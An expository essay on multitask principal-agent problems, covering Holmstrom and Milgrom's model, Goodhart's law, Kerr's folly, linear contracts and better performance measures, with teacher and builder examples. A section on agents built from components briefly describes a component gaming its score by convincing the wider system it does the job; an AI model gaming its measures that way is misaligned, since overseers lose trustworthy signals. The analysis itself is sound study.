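# Multitask incentive problems when only some contributions are measurable

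## Rewarding some tasks when others cannot be measured

A multitask incentive problem arises when one party does several kinds of work for another and pay can depend on only some of them. Teaching is the usual example. A school district wants its teachers to teach children reading and arithmetic, which standardised tests measure fairly well. It also wants children to leave school curious and able to think for themselves, which tests measure very little. Suppose the district adds a bonus to each teacher's salary for every point the class gains on the test.

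*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes this case from a debate over school reform in the United States at the time. Supporters of a bonus for exam results expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents preferred a flat salary because they expected the bonus to make teachers neglect creative thinking and spoken and written English in favour of the narrow skills on the exam. Both sides assumed that teachers respond to money, but they disagreed about whether the effort put into exam results would be additional or taken from other teaching.

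Economists call the district the principal, which here means the party that wants work done and sets the rewards, not the head of a school. The teacher is the agent, who does the work and chooses how to divide effort among its parts. Effort includes attention and preparation time as well as exertion. Incentive strength is how much the reward rises with one more unit of measured performance. A bonus of £50 a point is stronger than one of £10, and a fixed wage has a strength of zero. Teaching the tested skills is a measured task because its result affects the reward, while encouraging curiosity is an unmeasured task because its result cannot.

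### The theory with one task

In the older theory, on which later work builds, the agent has a single job. The agent puts in effort t at a personal cost of c·t²/2, so each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. Each unit is worth p to the principal. The principal cannot see t and observes only a result equal to t plus random error with mean zero and variance σ². For example, exam results may fall because half the class has flu that day. The agent is paid a fixed sum plus a rate a for each unit of measured result.

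The agent raises effort until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when c·t = a, so effort is a/c. A higher rate therefore draws more work. It also makes the agent's income swing with the noise, and the variance of that income is a²σ². Most people dislike such swings. If r measures how strongly the agent dislikes them, bearing the risk costs the agent the equivalent of r·a²·σ²/2 in money, and the principal has to make this up in the fixed sum or the agent will not take the job. Adding the two parties' gains together gives

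p·a/c − a²/(2c) − r·a²·σ²/2,

where the terms are the value of the work, the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk. The fixed sum drops out, since it only moves money from one party to the other. The total is largest when

a = p/(1 + r·c·σ²).

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) derives the same rule for p = 1. If there is no noise or the agent is indifferent to risk, the best rate is p, and the agent receives the full value of each extra unit. Noise, risk aversion and a steeply rising cost of effort all lower the best rate.

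Suppose p = 10, c = 1, r = 0.01 and σ² = 100. The best rate is 5, half the value of a unit of effort. The agent supplies 5 units, worth 50. Effort and risk cost 12.5 each, so the parties share a gain of 25. If the principal pays the full 10 instead, effort doubles and the work is worth 100, but effort and risk now cost 50 each, leaving no gain.

The formula assumes that an agent does no work when the rate is zero, but most teachers would teach conscientiously on a flat salary. Default effort is the work an agent does on a task without being paid specifically for it. In a one-task job, default effort does not change the best rate, because it adds the same amount of output at every rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is no longer true when the agent has several tasks.

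### The puzzle of the missing incentives

The best rate reaches zero only if noise or the agent's risk aversion is infinite, so nearly every employer with a usable measure should offer some performance pay. Yet most employees are on fixed pay, as Holmström observes, and firms use performance pay sparingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom found surprising examples. Home renovation contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and distressing for the homeowner, and commercial building contracts often include such a reward. In American fast food, franchisees pay the chain royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of chain-owned outlets typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. The two kinds of outlet are otherwise very similar, so noise can hardly explain such a large difference in incentives, though people who buy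 franchises may well be more willing to bear risk.

Evidence suggests that workers respond considerably to pay. If they did not, c would be large and the best rate would be low. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) describes a study by the economist Edward Lazear of a car-glass company that moved from fixed pay to piece rates (pay per item). Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of that came from the average worker producing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. A field experiment in a tree-planting firm found a gain of more than 20 per cent from the same change.

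Risk is a better explanation, but the evidence is mixed. If the formula is right, noisier jobs should have weaker incentives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that some studies of chief executives find this, while others find no relation or the reverse. This is partly because people who tolerate risk tend to choose risky work and accept strong incentives there, which hides the pattern. Research on farm contracts in Renaissance Italy found support for the theory after correcting for this. So risk probably does weaken incentives, but it is much less convincing as the reason employers with a good measure and responsive workers so often attach no reward to the measure at all.

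Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that rewarding an agent for one task can draw effort away from another that nobody can measure.

### Neglect, gaming and Goodhart's law

A bonus on test scores can fail in two ways that people often confuse. One is neglect, which is too little effort on a valuable unmeasured task, even when the measured result is real. For example, a teacher replaces the afternoon discussion with lessons on fractions. The children do learn fractions, and their scores accurately reflect this, but they are no longer asked open questions.

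Gaming means raising a measured score without raising the achievement it is meant to measure. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography pupils answers to the statewide test of basic skills to improve her own rating, a case Holmström and Milgrom mention in a footnote. Holmström recounts a larger case in Atlanta, where investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 public schools and found 178 teachers and head teachers guilty of correcting pupils' answers. Eleven teachers were convicted of racketeering in 2015.

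Retesting the same skill with new questions distinguishes neglect from gaming. Pupils whose teacher taught only fractions will still do well on any fair fractions test, but pupils who were given the answers to the original test will not. Drilling pupils in the exam's usual question formats falls somewhere in between, since they learn a bit less than their scores suggest. Auditing the scores can catch gaming, but it does nothing about neglect because the scores are accurate.

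Holmström also models the two separately. For tasks that differ in how easy they are to measure, he gives each task its own measure and makes one of them very noisy. For manipulation, he uses a single measure equal to e₁ + e₂, the sum of effort on two activities, when the principal values only e₁. Any bonus on that measure induces some worthless activity along with useful work, so the best bonus rate is below the full value of the work even without noise.

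According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people make it a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Gaming fits this definition because, for instance, a teacher who alters test scores changes the proxy but not how much students have learned.

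Neglect fits Goodhart's law less neatly, and whether the law applies depends on what the principal took the score to measure. Before there was a bonus, high arithmetic scores may have been a decent sign of a good education overall, because good teachers tended to produce both. Once teachers focus on arithmetic at the expense of discussion, the score no longer indicates how good the whole education is, and Goodhart's law applies. But if the district always read the score as a measure of arithmetic alone, it still measures arithmetic perfectly well, even though students have become less curious.

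Goodhart's law also applies when no one neglects unmeasured tasks or games the measure. A district that promotes its top-scoring teachers will promote some who were lucky, because the scores are noisy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the measure as the goal plus an error, and show that the harm depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is very weak. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large achievements, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower achievement.

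### Kerr's folly

Managers had a name for much of this problem before economists modeled it. The management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975 and updated it two decades later (Kerr, 1995). His examples include both neglect and gaming, but he doesn't distinguish between them. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, so professors do real research at their students' expense. Universities also hope that students will learn but reward them for grades, which leads to plagiarism and trade in ready-made term papers.

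His best example is an insurance company's claims division. Outstanding employees got an annual rise of 5 per cent, nearly everyone else got 4, and those guilty of gross negligence got 3. Employees who were absent or late three times within six months lost the entire rise. The company hoped for performance but got attendance, because excellent work added only one percentage point to the usual rise, while poor attendance could take away all four or five.

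Kerr blames a fascination with objective criteria, too much weight on highly visible behaviour, hypocrisy, and a concern for fairness over efficiency. He advises managers to find out what they currently reward and then to reward the behaviour they want. This is sound advice for the insurer, since somebody could have checked the claims, but it gives little help to the school district, which has no way to measure curiosity and so cannot reward it. Holmström similarly complains that Kerr says little about other ways to provide incentives. Kerr accepts that some employees will care about doing their job well without any formal reward, but he calls an employer who benefits from this a "fortunate bystander".

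### Agents that consist of components

So far the agent has been one person, but many agents are systems with working parts. A school acts as a single body when it signs a contract or admits a pupil, but its departments compete for money and timetable hours. Such a system is a whole agent, and a component is a part that does some of its work and may be rewarded, funded or kept according to a score. If the school funds its departments by exam results, the mathematics department is in roughly the same position with the school as the teacher was with the district.

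Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives a more abstract version. An agent that builds houses may have to divide the job and have one component handle stairs. That component should care about stairs only as parts of houses. But dividing the work is only useful if the component is smaller and simpler than the whole agent, so it cannot hold the whole agent's goals and works toward a narrower target instead.

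An example of neglect would be a well-made staircase that blocks the kitchen door. *Embedded Agency* raises the worry about gaming directly, asking how the whole agent can get a component to do X rather than merely "convince the wider system that I'm doing X".

The teacher's question carries over because the arrangement is similar. The whole agent is in the principal's position, the component is in the agent's, and a score decides what the component gets. The score can work as a wage, or it can decide which components survive, in which case high scorers spread whether or not any of them wants anything. The comparison could still fail, because a teacher has limited time and private reasons for dividing it one way or another, and a component may have neither. *Embedded Agency* concedes that treating subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic in one of its own examples.

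### The competing views

In the teacher's case, Holmstrom and Milgrom would weaken the reward for the measured task, sometimes to nothing, so that the teacher keeps putting effort into the rest of the job. Advocates of better measurement would keep the reward but base it on more of the work. Others would reorganise the work, either by giving the easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to another, or by restricting the activities that compete for an agent's time. A fourth group wants the principal to find agents who already care about the unmeasured work and to avoid undermining their motivation.

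There are two opposed views about components. One is that the classroom pattern will recur inside a single agent, and components that depend on a score will neglect whatever the score leaves out. The other is that a component is too unlike an employee for the economics to carry over, because it may have no private costs or wishes, and its designer can change how it works as well as how it is rewarded.

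## The case for weak incentives: the Holmström–Milgrom model

A school district that cuts its test bonus loses some teaching of the tested skills. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how much other teaching the district gains in return, and Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model formalizes this tradeoff. It uses the same elements as the one-task theory (effort, its cost, noise and risk), but treats effort as a list of amounts, one for each task.

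### The parts of the model

The agent makes a single choice of efforts t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, written t. These efforts cost the agent C(t) in money terms, which rises faster as effort increases. They bring the principal a benefit B(t), which rises more slowly as effort increases. Nobody needs to observe B. For example, a school district may care a great deal about its school leavers' curiosity without ever learning how curious they are.

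The two parties observe a result for each task, equal to the effort on it plus a random error, so x = t + ε. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and the matrix Σ gives their variances and covariances. A task is unmeasured when the variance of its error is infinite, because its result then carries no information about effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for fewer results than tasks, and for results that respond to activities the principal does not want, such as the manipulation of accounts.

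The principal pays a fixed sum β plus a rate aᵢ for each unit of result i. With a for the list of rates, expected pay is aᵀt + β, which is shorthand for a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ + β. The agent's dislike of risk, r, is the same at every level of wealth. The risky income is then worth exactly as much to the agent as a certain sum of

aᵀt + β − C(t) − (r/2)·aᵀΣa.

The quantity aᵀΣa is the variance of the agent's income. For two tasks with unrelated errors it equals a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂². The principal does not mind risk and expects to keep B(t) − aᵀt − β. Adding the two parties' positions cancels the pay and leaves the joint surplus

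B(t) − C(t) − (r/2)·aᵀΣa.

As before, β only determines how the surplus is divided. The best contract uses the rates that maximize the surplus, given that the agent will choose effort in their own interest.

In the one-task theory, risk was the only reason to pay less than the full value of the work. With several tasks, the principal may be unable to give the right incentives for every task even if the agent does not mind risk. Doing so would require paying the agent B itself, and the parties cannot write a contract on B because they do not observe it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that their results do not depend on risk aversion.

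### The agent's response and the best rates

The agent raises effort on each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. If Cᵢ is the cost of one more unit of effort on task i, with the other efforts held fixed, then

aᵢ = Cᵢ(t) for every task.

Tasks affect one another through this condition because Cᵢ can depend on how much the agent does of other tasks. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which the marginal cost of task 1 rises when the agent does one more unit of task 2. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes in effort cost. For example, a teacher who spends an evening marking fractions has less energy to prepare a discussion. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements. Going through each pupil's arithmetic, for instance, might make it easier for the teacher to draw those pupils into a discussion.

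To find the best rates, put Cᵢ in place of aᵢ in the surplus, which leaves only t to choose. Write C′ for the list of marginal costs, B′ for the list of marginal benefits and [Cᵢⱼ] for the table of cross-effects in cost. The surplus stops rising where

B′ − C′ − r[Cᵢⱼ]ΣC′ = 0,

and since C′ equals a, this rearranges to

a = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′,

where I is the identity matrix. If the errors are unrelated and no task affects the cost of another, the formula breaks up into aᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²), which is the one-task rule applied to each task separately. Having several tasks does not create a multitask problem by itself. The tasks have to interact, and here they interact in the agent's costs.

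Cross-effects in the benefit do not appear in the formula. Curious children may learn arithmetic faster, so that each kind of teaching makes the other more valuable. The district gains from this, but the teacher's pay and workload are the same either way, so the teacher has no reason to respond. Such effects still matter indirectly, because they change the marginal benefits in the formula. If arithmetic is nearly useless to a child who has stopped asking questions, the value of another hour of discussion rises sharply as discussion disappears, which lowers the best bonus on arithmetic.

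The formula holds only where the agent puts some effort into every task. Elsewhere, a zero rate can be best for a different reason. Take the earlier one-task figures, with work worth 10 a unit, r = 0.01 and σ² = 100, but suppose the agent does no unpaid work and the agent's cost of effort starts at 6 a unit and rises. No rate below 6 gets any work done, and a rate of 6 already imposes a risk cost of 18. The gain from the work, at most 4 a unit and falling, never covers that cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives for an activity, and it is one reason a principal may prefer no reward to a small one.

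### When one task has no measure

Suppose task 1 is teaching the tested skills and task 2 is encouraging curiosity, which has no measure. The teacher's two conditions are then C₁ = a₁ and C₂ = 0. The second condition means that the teacher encourages curiosity without being paid for it, up to the point where doing more would start to be a burden.

Suppose the bonus persuades the teacher to put one more unit of effort into the tested skills. That raises the marginal cost of task 2 by C₁₂, so it is no longer zero. The teacher brings it back to zero by cutting task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The district therefore gains B₁ from the extra unit and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. The best rate is

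a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where σ² is the variance of the error in the test. The top line is the net value of a unit of measured effort after the teacher has adjusted the rest of the job. Substitutes lower it and complements raise it.

The denominator discounts the bonus rate for risk, and there substitution between tasks raises the best rate. A teacher who can take effort from another task responds more to a given bonus than one who can only work longer hours, so the district gets more measured work for the same amount of risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that substitutes reduce the best rate. This is right in the cases that interest them, but a noisy test and a second task of little value can reverse it, so the case for weak incentives requires the neglected task to have substantial value. For example, with B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0.1, rσ² = 10 and C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, raising C₁₂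 from 0 to 0.5 raises the best rate from about 0.09 to 0.11.

Holmström distinguishes two ways to motivate work that is hard to measure. The principal can pay for it using whatever poor measure exists, or lower the reward for work that competes with it. If no measure exists, only the second is possible.

He also gives an argument for cutting the bonus that does not depend on exact formulas. Suppose the district can measure task 1 perfectly and pays the teacher its full value. The value of the last unit of effort on task 1 then equals the burden it puts on the teacher, so reducing that effort slightly loses almost nothing. If the tasks are substitutes, some of the effort moves to task 2, where the teacher has been doing too little and another unit is worth more than the burden it adds. A small cut in the bonus is therefore an improvement, but the best size for the cut depends on the numbers.

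### A worked example

Suppose there is no noise and the teacher's default effort is 1 on each task. Let u be the departure from default on the measured task and v the departure on the unmeasured one, so that the efforts are 1 + u and 1 + v. The cost is

C = u²/2 + v²/2 + k·u·v,

with k between −1 and 1. Doing the default amounts costs nothing, and the teacher finds it unpleasant to do either more or less. A positive k makes the tasks substitutes. Each unit of measured effort is worth p₁ to the district and each unit of unmeasured effort p₂.

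With a bonus at rate a on the measured task, the teacher's conditions are u + k·v = a and v + k·u = 0. So v = −k·u, which means that every extra unit of measured effort removes k units of the other kind. Solving for the efforts gives u = a/(1 − k²) and v = −k·a/(1 − k²). The surplus, compared with a fixed wage, changes by

[(p₁ − k·p₂)·a − a²/2] / (1 − k²),

which is largest at

a = p₁ − k·p₂.

Let p₁ = 1 and k = 0.5. A district that considered only the measured task would pay a rate of 1, the correct one-task rate when there is no noise. The table shows the total surplus at three rates, first when both kinds of effort are equally valuable and then when unmeasured effort is worth twice as much.

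| Rate | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Cost to the teacher | Surplus if p₂ = 1 | Surplus if p₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

When p₂ = 1, the best rate is 0.5, which raises the surplus by about 0.17 over a fixed wage. Paying the one-task rate of 1 leaves the district and its teachers no better off than with no bonus. Measured effort still more than doubles, so an evaluator who looked only at test results would call the bonus a great success.

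When p₂ = 2, the best rate is zero. The bonus of 1 now reduces surplus by 0.67, more than a fifth of the total. The extra measured effort and the lost unmeasured effort are each worth 1.33, so the net loss equals the teacher's added cost. The best rate is zero even though the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher responds readily to money, the two conditions that made missing incentives so puzzling in the one-task theory.

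If p₂ is greater than 2, the formula gives a negative rate, so the district would pay teachers more for lower scores. Teachers could then lower scores without effort by telling students not to try. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when agents can do this, the best rate is zero instead of negative. A fixed wage is therefore best whenever p₂ is 2 or more, not only when p₂ is exactly 2.

Stronger incentives are better when the two kinds of effort are complements. At k = −0.5 and p₂ = 1, the best rate is 1.5, more than a unit of measured effort is worth, because each unit brings half a unit of unmeasured effort with it. Anyone who argues against a bonus on multitask grounds is therefore claiming that k is positive. Teachers and economists may reasonably disagree about whether that is true in a given school.

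Weak incentives also produce less surplus than the district could get if it could measure both tasks. It would then pay the full value of each, and the surplus would be 2.67 when p₂ = 1 and 5 when p₂ = 2, compared with 2.17 and 3 under the best bonus on one task. Cutting the bonus protects the unmeasured work that teachers were already doing by default, but it doesn't get them to do more of it.

The default effort therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a teacher with the same costs would put no effort into curiosity unless paid for it. A bonus on test scores then has nothing to displace, and the best rate returns to 1 however valuable curiosity is. The recommendation to pay a low rate depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption, mentioned in a footnote, that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without being paid for it.

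### Proposition 1: the home contractor

A smaller bonus does serious damage when k is closer to 1. In the example, unmeasured effort falls to zero when the bonus rate reaches (1 − k²)/k, which is 1.5 when k = 0.5 and about 0.21 when k = 0.9. When the tasks are perfect substitutes, the agent's cost depends only on total effort, as if the agent were dividing hours between them, so any positive bonus rate reduces unmeasured effort to zero.

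Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely reward builders for finishing on time. Prompt completion can be measured, perhaps with some error, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice cannot. The contractor's cost depends on total effort across both kinds of work, and it is lowest at some positive total T because the contractor is content to work up to that point. Either kind of effort makes the job more valuable, but the job is worth nothing if the unmeasured kind is missing entirely. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor is risk-neutral (Proposition 1).

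The proof compares the possible rates.

- *Zero.* The contractor works T in total and does not care how it is divided. The homeowner asks for the most valuable division, which includes some unmeasured effort, so the job has a positive value. The contractor bears no risk.
- *Positive.* Moving an hour from careful work to fast work costs the contractor nothing and raises pay. The contractor keeps moving hours until no careful work is left, and the job is worth nothing. The cost is at least what it was at T, and there may be a risk cost on top.
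- *Negative.* The contractor avoids the measured work and gives all of T to the unmeasured work. The homeowner could have had the same division under a fixed wage by asking for it, without putting any risk on the contractor.

The result holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk, and risk aversion only makes nonzero rates worse. It also doesn't depend on measurement noise, so the homeowner should not tie pay to the completion date even if it can be measured exactly.

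Holmstrom and Milgrom think this accounts for the contrast with commercial building, where bonuses for timely completion are common. Commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check its quality, and a bonus for speed is less likely to reduce it. They admit another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design partway through, and each change would cancel a clause about the completion date. The contrast is consistent with the model but doesn't prove that quality is the reason for it.

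The proposition is unrealistic as a description of builders, because it implies that a bonus of a penny a day would eliminate courtesy and care as completely as a bonus of a hundred pounds. The penny has this effect in the model because the contractor starts out exactly indifferent between the two kinds of work, so any bonus makes the measured work preferable. The quadratic example, in which unmeasured effort shrinks gradually as the bonus grows, is a better guide to the effect of a moderate bonus.

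The favourable half of the result depends on the same indifference. The homeowner cannot check how the contractor divides the work under a fixed wage, but a contractor with no preference between tasks will divide it as asked. If the contractor slightly dislikes some of the careful work, such as talking to clients, the fixed wage loses its advantage. Because the contractor's cost depends almost entirely on total effort, even a slight dislike is enough to make the contractor stop doing the careful work. Removing a bonus does not remove an agent's other reasons to neglect unmeasured work.

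The other requirement is that T is greater than zero. If T were zero, a contractor would do no work for a fixed wage, and with a bonus would do only the fast work, which is worthless on its own. No contract of this kind would be worth signing. So Proposition 1 applies to agents who will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as asked.

Incentives stay weak even when quality can be measured, if the measure is poor. If the tasks are perfect substitutes and the homeowner wants both, the two rates must be equal, or the contractor will drop the task that pays less. Holmström points out that the difficulty of measuring quality then lowers the reward for quantity too. Suppose that each extra unit of total effort, properly divided, is worth b, that the marginal cost of total effort rises by c per unit, and that the two measurement errors are unrelated. The common rate is then b/(1 + r·c·(σ₁²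 + σ₂²)). If b = 10, c = 1 and r = 0.01, quantity is measured perfectly, and the error in measuring quality has a variance of 900, the rate is 1 for both tasks, compared with 10 if quantity were the whole job.

### Why pay is linear

So far we have assumed that pay rises in a straight line, and the principal has chosen only how steeply. This is a substantial restriction. The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that, with normally distributed noise, the principal does better by paying a flat wage and imposing a terrible punishment if the result falls below some very low level.

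Suppose diligence raises the average result from 0 to 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1. A diligent agent gets a result below −3 about 3 times in 100,000, and an idle one about 135 times. So the principal hardly ever punishes a diligent agent, but the threat can still deter idleness. By lowering the threshold and making the punishment harsher, the principal can get as close as desired to the outcome possible if effort were visible. If such contracts were practical, the trade-off between risk and incentives would almost disappear.

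Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but he did not think this alone justified assuming linear pay. He and Milgrom concluded that the agent in Mirrlees's example has too few options. Real agents see how things are going and adjust. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who is far short of a monthly target, or has already met it, may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month. Under a straight commission, a sale earns the same amount whenever it is made, so the salesperson gains nothing by moving it.

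Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved this formally. In the simplest version, the agent makes one sale or none in each period and chooses effort knowing everything that has happened so far. The agent's attitude to risk does not change with wealth, and effort has a money cost. Past luck therefore doesn't affect how the agent responds to incentives in the next period, so the best contract is the same in every period, a base payment plus a bonus for a sale. Over all periods, these payments add up to a fixed sum plus a commission on total sales, regardless of the order of the sales.

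There is also a continuous version, in which the agent controls the average drift of several randomly fluctuating totals. Its solution is the same as if the agent chose effort once, the errors were normal and the principal could use only linear pay, which is the setting of the 1991 model. Linear pay and a single choice of effort each look arbitrary alone, but assuming both gives the exact solution to the continuous version. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admitted applying it beyond those cases because it was so easy to use.

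### Where the linearity result is fragile

According to Edmans and Gabaix's *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, the theorem needs four assumptions to hold together: exponential utility (the unchanging attitude to risk), a money cost of effort, normal noise and continuous time. Relaxing the first doesn't always change the result much. Sannikov (2008) studied a continuous-time model with income effects and found that over short intervals the best contract resembles the linear one.

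The theorem is more sensitive to the assumption that the agent adjusts effort continuously. In Müller (2000), *Asymptotic efficiency in dynamic principal-agent problems*, the agent revises effort only at separate moments. However short the intervals between them, the principal can again get arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome, so linear pay is not the best available. This is a problem for the theorem because nobody literally adjusts effort continuously.

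Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, pointed out that most of the 1987 results show pay to be linear in counts of events, not in sums of money. If a shop's daily profit is 0, 1 or 2, the theorem allows a separate payment for each kind of day, so two days at 1 need not earn the manager the same as one day at 0 and one at 2, although the total profit is equal. A commission on profit requires a stronger form of linearity. Hellwig and Schmidt could recover it with separate periods only as an approximation that improves as the periods get shorter. They also had to assume that the principal sees only the final total and that the agent can destroy profits unnoticed.

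Hellwig, in *On the Role of Boundary Solutions in Principal-Agent Problems with Effort Costs*, disputes that linear contracts are optimal when the agent's cost depends on the average return from effort. In these models, the best actions lie at the limit of what the agent can do, and the principal can usually induce them with less risk than a linear contract would impose. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied a different class of multitask models and found that the best schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that a small change in circumstances can make the agent's effort collapse.

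More recent work defends linear pay on other grounds. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) considers a principal who knows the average result of every combination of efforts but not how results vary around the average, and who judges a contract by its worst case. Expected pay under a linear contract depends only on the averages, so it is the same however results vary around them. Zuo proves that, for any number of tasks, some linear contract has a worst case at least as good as that of any other contract. Gabriel Carroll had earlier proved a similar result for a principal who does not know everything the agent can do.

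These results make it less surprising that linear contracts are so common, but they do not justify the 1991 formulas. Zuo's agent is risk-neutral, so there is no discount for risk. The agent also dislikes work from the first unit, and so makes no effort without incentives. Finally, the agent produces a signal for each task, so no task is unmeasured.

The multitask part of the argument hardly depends on the shape of the pay contract. Even if the principal pays according to some other function of the measured result, with targets, cliffs or punishments, effort on the unmeasured task still cannot change the agent's pay. The agent therefore still chooses that effort where C₂ = 0, and more measured effort displaces it exactly as before. A better-designed contract can reduce the cost of risk, which is in the denominator of the formula for a₁, but the displacement in the numerator remains. In the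 worked example, which has no noise, no contract based on the test improves on a bonus of 0.5 when p₂ = 1.

The same reasoning extends Proposition 1 from linear contracts to any contract that bases pay on the completion date. If the contractor does any careful work, the last hour of it earns nothing, so it must be no burden, which happens only when total effort is T. The homeowner could get the same total, divided in the same way, by paying a fixed wage. If the contractor does no careful work, the job is worthless.

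## The case for better measures

No contract based on the completion date alone can protect a builder's careful work, but the homeowner might find a better measure on which to base payment. If a surveyor inspected the joinery and plaster before the final payment, the builder would have a reason to work carefully as well as quickly. On this view, the problem is the measure, and a principal who improves it can keep the incentives strong.

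The economist George Baker worked out much of the theory behind this view in papers published in 1992 and 2002. He treated noise and distortion as separate faults in a measure. Distortion is the gap between the mix of effort that a measure rewards and the mix that the principal wants. A school test score can be unaffected by luck and still be distorted if it rewards drilling but not discussion. Baker showed that distortion can make a low rate of incentive pay best even when the agent is indifferent to risk.

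### Distortion as an angle

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) gives a simple version of the argument. The agent divides effort between two tasks, e = (e₁, e₂). This effort is worth f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ to the principal, where f lists the value of a unit of each kind of effort. The principal cannot write a contract on that value and can pay only for a measure equal to g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ plus noise with variance σ², where g lists how much a unit of each kind of effort raises the measure. Effort costs the agent |e|²/2 = (e₁² + e₂²)/2, and r measures the agent's dislike of risk.

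At a rate a for each unit of the measure, one more unit of effort on task 1 earns ag₁ and costs e₁. The agent therefore chooses e₁ = ag₁ and e₂ = ag₂. The measure alone fixes the mix of effort, and the rate only scales it up or down. The joint surplus is

a(f·g) − a²|g|²/2 − r·a²σ²/2,

which is largest at

a = f·g/(|g|² + rσ²).

Without noise, this rate equals (|f|/|g|)·cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. The first factor corrects for units, since a test marked out of 200 needs half the rate of the same test marked out of 100. The second factor is the effect of distortion. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in using the angle to measure distortion.

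Holmström's model of manipulation is the special case f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, and the best rate without noise is one half.

At the best rate, the surplus is (f·g)²/(2(|g|² + rσ²)). A principal who could pay for the value itself would get e = f and a surplus of |f|²/2. Without noise, distortion reduces the surplus to a share cos²θ of that amount. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that noise multiplies this share by a second factor, |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²), so the losses from distortion and risk can be separated.

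Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, with f = (1, 1), and there is no noise. The table shows what happens as the measure responds more to the second task.

| Measure g | Angle | Best rate | Effort on tasks 1 and 2 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 45° | 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 50% |
| (1, 0.25) | 31° | 1.18 | 1.18 and 0.29 | 74% |
| (1, 0.5) | 18° | 1.20 | 1.20 and 0.60 | 90% |
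| (1, 1) | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% |

A measure only half as sensitive to the second task as to the first recovers four fifths of the loss, so most of the benefit of improving a test comes well before the test is perfect. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, works through the measure (2, 1), which points in the same direction as (1, 0.5), and finds a best rate of 0.6 and the same 90 per cent.

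### Ignored tasks and drained tasks

In the top row of the table, the agent does nothing on the second task, but would also do nothing on it under a fixed wage, because default effort is zero and the costs of the two tasks are separate. There is therefore no reason to weaken the bonus. Gibbons notes that separate costs rule out the potentially important case where actions compete for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived their fixed wage from that case.

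The argument for better measures does not depend on that omission, though. In the earlier teacher example, each added unit of tested work displaced half a unit of discussion. A bonus on the tested skills alone could raise the surplus by only 0.17 when discussion was worth 1 a unit, the same as tested work, and no bonus was worthwhile when discussion was worth 2.

Suppose the district replaces the test with one that also responds to discussion, but half as strongly. Let u and v again be the departures from default effort on tested work and discussion. At a rate a, the teacher sets u + v/2 = a and v + u/2 = a/2, which gives u = a and v = 0. The reward for discussion exactly offsets the extra burden from tested work. The district can now safely pay the full rate of 1, and the surplus rises by 0.5 whether discussion is worth 1 or 2, even though a fixed wage was best in one of those cases under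 the old test.

The more strongly the tasks compete, the better the new test has to be. If each added unit of tested work would displace k units of discussion, the test must be at least k times as sensitive to discussion as to tested work to keep effort from shifting away from discussion. For a teacher with k = 0.9, the half-sensitive test would still pull effort away. For the home contractor, who regards all hours as interchangeable, the measure must be equally sensitive to both tasks. The jobs where neglect is most severe therefore need the best measures.

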